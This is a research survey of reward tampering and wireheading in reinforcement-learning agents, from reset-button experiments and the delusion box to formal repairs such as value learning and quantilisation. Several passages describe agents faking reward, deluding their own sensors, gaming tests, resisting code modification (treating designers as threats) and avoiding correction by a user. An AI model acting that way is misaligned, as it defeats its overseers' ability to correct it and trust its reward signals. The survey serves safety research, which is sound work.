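The tampering action set all three needs to zero, so using it on the first step gave the agent the full 0.75 at once. After that, the agent lost as much reward when the needs grew as it regained by using the action again, so repeated use could not raise its total from the needs above 0.75. Reaching the goal added up to 1, with a small deduction for time. In the main task, DoorKey, the shortest solution typically took 17 steps, so an agent that followed it would lose only about 0.02.

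An ideal agent would therefore press once or twice and then finish the task. Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified grid, the reset was worth only 0.012 or 0.048 to such an agent, depending on how fast the needs grew.

Each agent trained for two million steps with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO used advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to a standard spread.

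| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Share of steps spent pressing reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

Altogether, the reset cut the number of successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2, and in a second task, KeyCorridor, from 20 of 20 to none. The satisfaction reward helped when the agents could not tamper with it. In DoorKey, with normalisation on and slow-growing needs, it raised the number of successful runs from 11 of 20, with the task reward alone, to all 20. Adding the reset, which let the agents fill the satisfaction signal themselves, cut this to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone.

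Metoyer reads the result as showing that the agents failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on 14.3% of steps, and the last column of the table shows that trained agents with slow-growing needs pressed it less often than that. The trained agents' choices overall were close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and they wandered until time nearly ran out.

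Metoyer suggests that random behaviour was already almost good enough for the satisfaction reward. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low throughout. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the cap. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then have outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Nearly all the agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within the first 27,344 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before getting worse. Metoyer says that this fits the explanation but doesn't test it. The experiments also covered only two small tasks and one learning method, with most of its settings unchanged. Agents might have done better if PPO had pushed them harder to settle on one course of action.

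As expected from the mathematics, the cap meant that a policy could not gain by abandoning the task. But it only limited how much reward a policy could get and did not ensure that PPO would find the best policy. A learning-progress reward whose total equals the first error minus the last has the same limitation, although Metoyer did not test one.

### A price on tampering, and the predictions that failed

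Penalising the agents for each press solved the problem in DoorKey when the penalty was large enough. With normalisation on and slow-growing needs, a penalty of 0.01 raised the successes only from 1 to 3 of 20, but 0.1 restored all 20. At 0.1 per press, a random agent would lose about 9 points in a full episode, far more than the task's maximum reward. Learning was still slower than with no reset. The remedy works only if the designers know which action tampers with the reward and the agent cannot tamper with the penalty.

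Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 to fail, and predicted in writing before training that 17 of 20 agents would still press at least once per episode and only 3 would solve the task. Only 7 pressed that often, and all 20 solved it. This was one of 9 failed hypotheses out of 23. Metoyer recorded digital fingerprints of the predictions in the later rounds, so readers can check the prediction files against them, but they have to take Metoyer's word for the dates.

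Several of the other failures concerned agents that lacked the reset and repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the same need. In DoorKey with normalisation on, none did this when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did at a growth rate of 1/30 per step. Metoyer's formula for the strength of this temptation gave wrong predictions when the discount or the size of the bonus changed. Another idea was that agents fell into the habit before they had found the goal. Starting them in the goal room should then have helped, but 10 of 20 still developed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. In KeyCorridor, Metoyer expected 12 of 20 agents to do it at the fastest growth rate, but none were doing it by the end of training.

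At a growth rate of 1/20, the agents with this habit lost more than a point of satisfaction reward per episode, because their other two needs went unmet. Metoyer had also expected needs that kept growing back to speed up learning by adding urgency, but they had no consistent effect. Agents whose needs never grew back typically first solved the task after about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 at a growth rate of 1/160 and 222,000 at 1/640. The improvement probably came from the one-time reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which amounts to a hint about how to solve the task.

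The rule for spotting the habit misclassified agents twice. It counted any agent with more than five pick-ups or door movements per episode, and an agent that has learned nothing can easily exceed that by chance in 640 steps. Metoyer found the mistakes by watching replays, and from then on applied the label only where repeated pick-ups or door movements earned reward.

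## Ideal agents and the delusion box, 2000–2013

Experiments like Metoyer's use a real learning method, so it is hard to separate what a reward favours from what the method happens to find. Some theorists avoid this problem by working out what an agent with no practical limits would do. The best known of these ideal agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *AIXIjs*, a website with small working versions of AIXI and related agents, introduces these agents as attempts to define rational behaviour when computing power is not a constraint.

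### AIXI and the early warnings

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter includes the reward in each input to the agent, AIXI, and gives it the usual task of maximising the sum of future rewards. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its world. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each step, AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it observed.

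Write h for the history of actions and observations so far, and ρ(h) for the total weight of the programs that fit it. The probability of a next observation o is the share of the remaining weight that predicts it. AIXI then takes the action a with the highest value:

value of a = Σ P(o | h, a) × (reward in o + value of the best next action)

The sum covers every possible observation, and the calculation extends to some future horizon. No computer could carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

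Unlike the work-or-press learner, AIXI can use the programs consistent with its past observations to predict that pressing a button would produce reward, even if it has never pressed it. A low initial chance of pressing therefore gives no protection.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) includes a section on wireheading in its discussion of self-improving machines and their goals. He also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on rewards to train it to do what they wanted.

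In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification and guard whatever measures their utility against corruption, though he allowed for exceptions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent favours it. Omohundro's prediction is compatible with the earlier one, despite sounding like its opposite, because the two concern different utility functions. A robot that favours clean floors loses by fooling its own dirt sensor, whereas one that favours good sensor readings does not. AIXI is like the second robot because its utility is the reward it receives.

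### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned the worry into a formal model. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. Every action has two parts: something the agent does to the world, and a short program d for the box to run. The world sends out an observation, the box applies d to it, and the agent receives the result:

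what the agent observes = d(what the world sent)

The delusion box's program, d, initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that produces any observation it likes. The box represents whatever a capable agent might do to its own sensors or to the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau then asked what four agents would do with the delusion box. All four learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

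| Agent | Utility | How it weights the future | Uses the box constantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | Equally, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen once | Half as much for each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation | Equally, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
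| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only one moment, a fixed number of steps ahead | No |

They presented their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and did not claim to have full theorems and proofs for all of them.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum. So the agent will certainly use the box once

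P > P × r + 1 − P

Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.2 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than about 56% sure that the box exists. With an expected reward of 0.6, as in the work-or-press system, the threshold is about 71%. An agent that expects more reward without the box loses more if the box doesn't exist, so it needs to be surer.

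These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent may well switch at a lower P. If it expected to earn r by honest work whether or not the box existed, and nothing from a failed attempt to use the box, it would switch as soon as P exceeded r, which is 20% in the first case and 60% in the second.

The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become confident about the box, and AIXI does not always explore. In *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the website, Aslanides (2016) gave a small version of the agent a strong initial belief that the squares next to it were traps. The agent expected to lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but only 1 a step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never learned that there were no traps. An agent with a similar belief about the delusion box might never try it.

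The goal-seeking agent can program the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that meets its goal. If that sequence takes k steps and really achieving the goal takes n, the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 2^(k − n). For a goal that takes 10 steps to achieve but only 3 to fake, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough. The agent will therefore fake harder goals at lower probabilities. This result depends on Ring and Orseau's choice to define the agent's goal by what it observes.

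A prediction-seeking agent wants observations that are easy to predict, and the box can supply them without limit. The agent first has to make some errors to learn what kind of world it is in. Each error rules out worlds with at least half the remaining weight, so narrowing the possibilities to a world with weight w takes about −log₂ w errors. If all the worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/16, about four errors are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them. Identifying the exact world could take a thousand errors if its shortest description were a thousand bits long. The agent therefore finds out about the box long before it understands its surroundings, and then switches to a sequence it can predict, like the blank screen in the television example.

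The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. Its utility is highest when ρ(h) is lowest, which happens when its observations have ruled out as many candidate worlds as possible. Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, each containing a box, and each look at the real world rules out half of those left. After three looks, one world is left and ρ(h) has fallen to an eighth of its value. If the agent instead spends those three steps watching a sequence it programmed into the box, it would see the same sequence in all eight worlds, so ρ(h) doesn't fall.

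Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that a knowledge-seeking agent cannot put new knowledge into its own observations, because it already knows what it would put there. He thought seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

Ring and Orseau argued only that the agent would not use the box *consistently*, so it might still try it out. Their argument covers only an idealised version of the agent that can already foresee how the true world will respond, though they expected the learning version to behave similarly. The argument also does not cover an agent that can edit its own score, ρ(h), because the box can change what the agent observes but not how it calculates that score.

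### From reward to survival

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the delusion box to overwrite its reward and leave its other inputs unchanged, so it can still observe the world. The other two agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, have to replace their observations and so blind themselves. Ring and Orseau compared the agents' use of the box with human drug use, and thought the blind agents resembled it more closely.

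Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that can see but gets the maximum reward whatever it does would still act if the world could change its code. In the second half of their paper, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They then considered a simple case in which the reward agent's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that repeats one action for ever and makes the box output a reward of 0. The original code sets the reward to 1 for as long as it runs, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. This makes the reward agent's utility function identical to the survival agent's. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they behave identically.

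Suppose such an agent looks 100 steps ahead and has a 1% chance at each step of being permanently replaced. It expects to collect about 63 of the possible 100 points. Because its reward is already at the maximum, it can raise its total only by making itself safer, which could add up to 37 points. Its designers would be one of the dangers, since they would presumably want to repair it.

The equivalence is strict only in this special case and only for agents that already know their world, though Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave in much the same way. The equivalence also requires an agent that can represent changes to its own code. The original AIXI cannot do this, because its mathematics places its computation outside the world. Orseau told Muehlhauser that such an agent can predict that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and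 limbs, but assumes that its computation will continue as before. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Ring and Orseau for the danger that reward agents will hijack their reward, but suggests that these agents may be unable to protect their own hardware because they do not model themselves. The disagreement is about the agent's design, and the survival result applies to an agent that takes its future code into account.

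Survival can also conflict with learning. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, a particular action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the survival agent is confident enough that the action does this, it never tries it again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe.

The prediction-seeking agent has a worse version of the same conflict, because watching for danger means receiving observations that it may fail to predict. The goal-seeking agent might pursue its goal without the box, or it might first find somewhere safe to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggested it could do "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating". The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, since a simpleton learns nothing. The threat of modification therefore makes it more timid, but it still seeks knowledge as well as survival.

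### An agent that watched static

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent works only if the world contains no randomness, a serious flaw that Orseau admitted. In a deterministic world, the agent can be surprised only because it does not yet know which world it is in, so every surprise rules out some possible worlds. If the world may be random, noise can also lower ρ(h).

Suppose a switch lights either a red or a blue lamp, and the agent gives equal weight to a theory that predicts red and a theory that predicts blue. Pressing the switch halves ρ(h) only the first time, because that press shows which theory is right. If the agent watches a fair coin instead, every toss halves ρ(h), even though both theories predict the coin equally well. After 100 tosses, the agent has accumulated 100 bits of surprise and learned nothing about the lamp. Orseau said that the agent could stare at a detuned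 television forever, and that one might well call this self-delusion.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed the agent by changing its utility to information gain, here the shift in its weights on the candidate worlds. The agent now gets nothing from the coin, and it gets 1 bit the first time it presses the switch and nothing afterwards. Learning progress deals with noise in a similar way. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two kinds of knowledge-seeker are equivalent when every candidate world is deterministic.

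Orseau and colleagues also showed that the new agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A prediction-seeking agent would be perfectly suited to a place where every observation is the same, even though there is no information to gain there.

Aslanides tested small versions of these agents in a 10 × 10 maze. When he put a source of random observations next to the starting point, the two agents that sought surprise stayed and watched it, while the one that sought information explored normally. He also ran each agent 50 times without that source, for 200 steps per run. Using a model that treated each square separately, the information-seeker visited 98.8% of the squares it could reach, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the surprise-seekers. He thought the weaker surprise-seeker did worse partly because the approximate planning method had difficulty with a utility that has no upper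 limit.

In one version of Aslanides's maze experiment, the agents knew there was exactly one dispenser and had only to find it. The dispenser gave a reward at random on three steps out of four. Once the surprise-seekers found it, they stayed beside it because nothing else in the maze was still unpredictable. They collected more reward than the agent whose goal was reward, even though they were not seeking it. Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward agent's poor performance. He considered two possibilities, one of them a bug, but found neither plausible.

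### Knowledge as a goal

In the same version of the maze, the information-seeker wandered at random once it had found the dispenser, because it had nothing left to learn and its goal did not include reward.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) listed as an advantage that the agent needs no teacher and explores its world as well as possible. He proved that, under certain conditions, its exploration is optimal in the long run. The agent also avoids the standard trade-off in reinforcement learning between exploring and collecting known rewards, because exploring is its whole task.

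For most purposes, though, nobody can direct an agent that has no teacher. It would not clean a floor unless cleaning taught it something, and it would stop once it had learned how floors behave. It could also learn a great deal from experiments that people would want to prevent, such as setting fire to a building to see how the fire spread. Its avoidance of traps offers little reassurance, because in this theory a trap is a place where the agent itself can no longer learn.

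Knowledge-seeking is easier to defend as a stage in training than as a final goal, because it removes the incentive to fake success largely by leaving the agent no task to succeed at. The next two proposals are meant to keep the task.

### Dewey's value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, appeared at the same conference as Ring and Orseau's paper. Dewey argued that a reinforcement-learning agent will alter its environment to get rewards whether or not this achieves what its designers intended. In his alternative, the agent does not start with a fixed utility function. It has a pool of possible ones, and a rule that gives each a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

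value of a = Σ P(future | a) × Σ P(U | future) × U(future)

The inner sum is over the utility functions U in the pool. A reward can still help the agent decide which of them is right, but only as evidence. If the agent sets its own reward to 1, its history shows that it did so, and a sensible rule would give that reward no weight.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich either at home or at work. Suppose the person is equally likely to want it at either place. A correct delivery is worth 1 at home and 0.6 at work, where the sandwich arrives cold, and a wrong delivery is worth 0. If the drone reads the person's calendar before setting off, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it goes to the home without checking, its expected utility is only 0.5. The drone therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants,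 while a pure reward agent would have one only to the extent that it affected the reward.

Suppose the drone can also edit the calendar. If its rule treats every calendar entry as true, it can write "home" and expect a utility of 1, because the formula uses the drone's beliefs after the edit. If the rule accounts for who wrote the entry, the edit destroys the evidence, and the drone's expected utility drops to 0.5. Whether the edit raises expected utility therefore depends on the rule, and in Dewey's design somebody has to supply both the rule and the pool of utility functions. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later tried to remove the incentive to shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

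### Hibbard's model-based utility

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the knowledge-seeking agent's goal was too specialised for the many things people might want machines to do. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he started from how he evaluated his own motives. His dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this on his model of the world, which he had built partly from his observations. Watching a film that evening would not change his beliefs about the dogs.

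His agent does the same in two steps. It uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment, and then computes its utility from the state of the world in that model. As it may be unsure of the state z, it takes an average:

utility of h = Σ P(z | h, model) × U(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a true-or-false variable that is reset at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. The agent can also use a simple delusion box to overwrite what it sees.

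| The guess has to match | Average without the box | Average with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in its model of the world | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent whose utility is defined by its observations benefits from the delusion box, because the box can display whatever the agent guessed. Hibbard's agent can predict from its model that the box would hide the variable it is trying to guess without changing it, reducing its guesses to chance. To score well, it has to keep its information about the world accurate. This kind of agent fits Omohundro's prediction about protecting measurements from corruption.

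Hibbard acknowledged that he had offered two examples and no general proof. He also noted that in a world without randomness, the agent would not need to keep observing once its model was accurate, so it would have no reason to avoid the box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* supports his main point in a different formal setting, where an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world and not on what it senses.

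The harder problem is specifying, before the agent has a model, what it should value. In Hibbard's approach, designers write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches. It may find no match, several matches, or the wrong match, such as a variable that represents Smith's medical records. In that last case, the agent would do well by altering the records, which is another form of wireheading.

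In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard responded to the worry about inaccurate models by arguing that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading. His example was that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The reply is fair, but he would discover that mistake at once, whereas an agent that confused health with health records could keep getting high utility as long as nobody examined the patient.

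Hibbard also proved that the agent would not rewrite its own utility function to make deluding itself worthwhile, because it would judge the change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, that its discount is constant and that the environment cannot read or write its program. The last assumption excludes the situation in which Ring and Orseau's reward agent turned into a survival machine. The proof also applies to agents without model-based utility, so a reward agent would keep its utility function too and go on using the delusion box.

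### A wireheading tile

Aslanides's software includes a demonstration of wireheading. A reward-maximising agent that plans six steps ahead explores a maze containing a dispenser like the one in his other experiments, which gives 100 points on three steps out of four. The maze also contains a blue tile that changes the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely. That is more than a hundred trillion times the dispenser's average reward per step.

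At first, the agent searches for the dispenser as usual. Once it is within six steps of the tile, it stops searching and goes straight there. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent never does anything useful again.

Aslanides built the demonstration as an illustration, and it does not test whether an agent would discover wireheading for itself. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on one, so its model must already have included what the tile does. A learner without that information would have had to come across the tile by chance. The agent's idleness also depended on the maze, where nothing could change its code or restore its sensors, so it had nothing to guard against.

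## Formal repairs for a reward the agent can corrupt, 2016–2021

Dewey left designers to work out how a value learner should weigh reward as evidence. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, both then at the Australian National University, proposed a rule for this in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Over the next five years, Everitt and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, found several other ways to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward. Each relies on assumptions that might not hold in a real system.

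### Reward as evidence

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the agent takes a single action, which leads to some state of the world, s. A person with the true utility function looks at the state and sends back a reward, which the agent's sensor may alter on the way.

The agent predicts this reward in two ways. B(r | s) is the probability of seeing reward r in state s, allowing for anything the agent has done to its sensor. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the sum of these probabilities over all the functions that give s the value r. C(r | s) is therefore the probability of seeing r in s if the sensor worked.

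Like the drone that could edit the calendar, an agent that treats reward as evidence can still gain by tampering. Suppose a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values these outcomes at 0 and −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one that values them at 0 and 1. If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor read 1, only the perverse function fits the reading. The agent can foresee that it will then believe losing was good, so it gives the plan a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that, without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

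Their restriction allows only actions after which the two predictions agree:

B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reward r and every state s that might follow

In the chess example, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B after the tampering but only 1/3 under C, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with a working sensor has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

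The general proof is short. After seeing reward r, the agent's belief in a utility function u that predicted r is C(u) / C(r | s), and its belief in any other function is zero. To find the belief it expects to end up with, the agent multiplies by B(r | s), which cancels C(r | s) when the predictions agree and leaves C(u). The agent can still learn from the reward it gets, but it cannot pick an action in order to believe something more convenient. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your mind about whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. The value of an allowed action becomes

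value of a = Σ P(s | a) × Σ C(u) × u(s)

and the observed reward no longer appears in it.

This rule is attractive because designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only among states with working sensors.

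But the designers must supply beliefs C that match B wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter did this in their test with two states where they knew the sensor worked, and they left open how to do it for a large or infinite set of utility functions. Their proof also covers only one action and one reward. Over a longer sequence of actions, an agent that simply maximised utility under its current beliefs would have a reason to avoid learning, because learning would change what it pursued later.

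### Two worlds that look the same

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well any agent could do if it did not know where its reward was wrong. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than one that knows everything about its world.

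By their no-free-lunch theorem, if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption hides the difference. The work-or-press system illustrates this.

| Action | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
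|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Press | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the button gives a false reading. In world B, pressing the button is best and the sensor overstates the value of work. A system that works for 100 steps has no regret in A and a regret of 60 in B, while one that always presses has a regret of 60 in A and none in B. Splitting the time evenly gives a regret of 30 in both worlds. No strategy has a better worst case, because the system's observations are the same in both.

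In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

Designers normally know something about where corruption is likely, so the theorem mostly shows that they have to state what they know. Everitt and colleagues next made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent could reach any state and stay there, that most states had a decent true reward, and that only a few could be corrupt. An ordinary reward maximiser could still lose almost everything, and so could an agent that used reward only as evidence. Their regret per step could reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.99 with 100 such states.

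The second agent fails because it can check a state's reward only by being in that state. If the state it prefers is corrupt, nothing it observes there will reveal the corruption. Value reinforcement learning also uses reward as evidence, and it can address this problem only because its designers specify what a working sensor would show.

### Feedback from somewhere else

One repair is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. Everitt and colleagues called this decoupled reinforcement learning.

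Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts its feedback. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the true rewards might be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can ask about both states from each of them. If it gets "0 and 1" both times, those must be the true rewards, because any others would require both states to be corrupt.

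The agent can work out every true reward if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each reward either from a state it knows to be sound or from more than 2q states. With 10 corrupt states, 21 states are enough, because at least 11 of them must show the true reward. The agent's average regret per step then falls towards zero.

The theorem favours feedback that can describe distant situations, such as stories or careful evaluations that people give when the robot is back in the laboratory. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really valuable. Inferring what a person wants from their actions works less well, because actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which a faulty state makes a person always appear to want the agent there, so the agent stays forever.

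This repair assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. The majority vote would fail if a person made the same mistake about the shower whichever room they were in. Everitt and colleagues also left open what happens if the agent can change the corruption itself, for example by building a delusion box around its sensors.

### Choosing at random among good options

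An agent with no second viewpoint can still avoid optimising too hard. Everitt and colleagues adapted Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among options that score well instead of taking the one that scores highest.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968 has about 32 to pick from. It has roughly a 3% chance of landing on the corrupt state, and all the others are worth at least 0.968, so on average it gets at least 0.94. A maximiser goes straight to the corrupt state if that shows the highest reward, and may get nothing. In general, with q corrupt states out of n, the best threshold and the resulting guarantee are

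threshold = 1 − √(q/n)

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Randomising helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. It would gain nothing if corruption were spread across states at random.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisers against Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and usually takes the best. The test used a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9.

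| Goal squares | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantiliser with threshold 0.2, true reward | Quantiliser with threshold 0.8, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward does not reveal the problem. The quantilisers did far better on true reward, but their results varied widely from run to run because a run that picked the corrupt square had to keep it. The 0.05 is odd because, with one goal square, an even choice between the goal and the corrupt square should give about 0.45. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the shortfall.

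The method works only when good options far outnumber corrupt ones, and its guarantee weakens when the agent must spend time travelling between rewards. Picking actions at random can also fail, because if most actions lead to the same corrupt state, the agent will usually end up there. The version for general environments avoids this by choosing among policies that earn their rewards in different places, but it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy first, so it is useful only as theory.

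### Planning with the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2019) studied why an agent would tamper with its reward. It used causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's actions, its rewards and everything in between as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. However capable the agent is, it has an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions through that thing to a reward. Such a path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one.

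The diagrams separate tampering with the reward function, as when a cleaning robot rewrites its penalty rule, from tampering with the function's inputs, as when the robot breaks its camera.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated reward-function tampering with a small grid containing one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent can push these objects around, and at each step it gets

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

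The designers want diamonds, so the weights should be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but by mistake they start the other way round. Walking over the square where the user stands sets them correctly. Two other squares each flip one weight when the agent steps on them.

An ordinary reward maximiser flips the diamond weight, so that both weights are 1, and then collects everything. The three objects together would give a reward of 3 at each step, compared with 1 for the diamond under the correct weights.

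The first repair goes back to Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite all their own code. In this repair, the agent judges every future state by its current reward function. With the mistaken weights, two rocks are worth 2 and all three objects are worth only 2 − 1 = 1. Flipping the diamond weight does not change this calculation, so the agent has no reason to flip it.

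The agent's behaviour toward the user depends on whether it considers that a new reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. Omohundro predicted this kind of self-protection, which here preserves a mistaken goal. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it would keep its current goal whatever happened. It doesn't avoid the user, and it starts pursuing diamonds once it has passed the user's square.

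| Agent | Flips a weight? | What it does about the user | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Yes | Avoids correction | Rocks and the diamond |
| Uses its current function and foresees changes | No | Avoids correction | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | No | Neither avoids nor seeks correction | Rocks, then the diamond once corrected |
| Tries to learn the intended function | No | Goes to the user as soon as it can | The diamond |

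The last agent is a value learner like Dewey's, with the user's corrections as its evidence. This gives it an incentive to learn, perhaps too strong a one, since it might interrogate the user by force. Its designers must also specify how corrections relate to the true reward function, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a correction it should accept. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no such incentive to influence the user. But it also doesn't plan for the goal a change would give it, so it may end up unable to achieve that goal.

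These results require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

### When the inputs are false

Judging the future by the current reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function receive information about only four nearby squares, and stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to that view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent can add four fakes and then walk to the goal area. The unchanged reward function gives this plan a high score because the predicted input contains the fake diamonds.

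The remedy therefore has to change the reward function's input. Everitt and colleagues showed that a function of the whole history of actions and observations can always solve the problem in principle, provided some fixed course of action reliably does the task, because it can reward only that course of action. In the grid, it would reward the agent for going up, going right and then stopping. But designers who knew enough to write this function could program the moves directly.

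Hibbard's more practical option is to make the reward depend on the agent's model of the world. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures will not believe that it has four diamonds. This works if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly, the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going, and the agent has no reason to corrupt its own model. Everitt and colleagues handled the last condition in the same way as before, by having the agent judge future states with its current model and ignore the possibility that the model will change.

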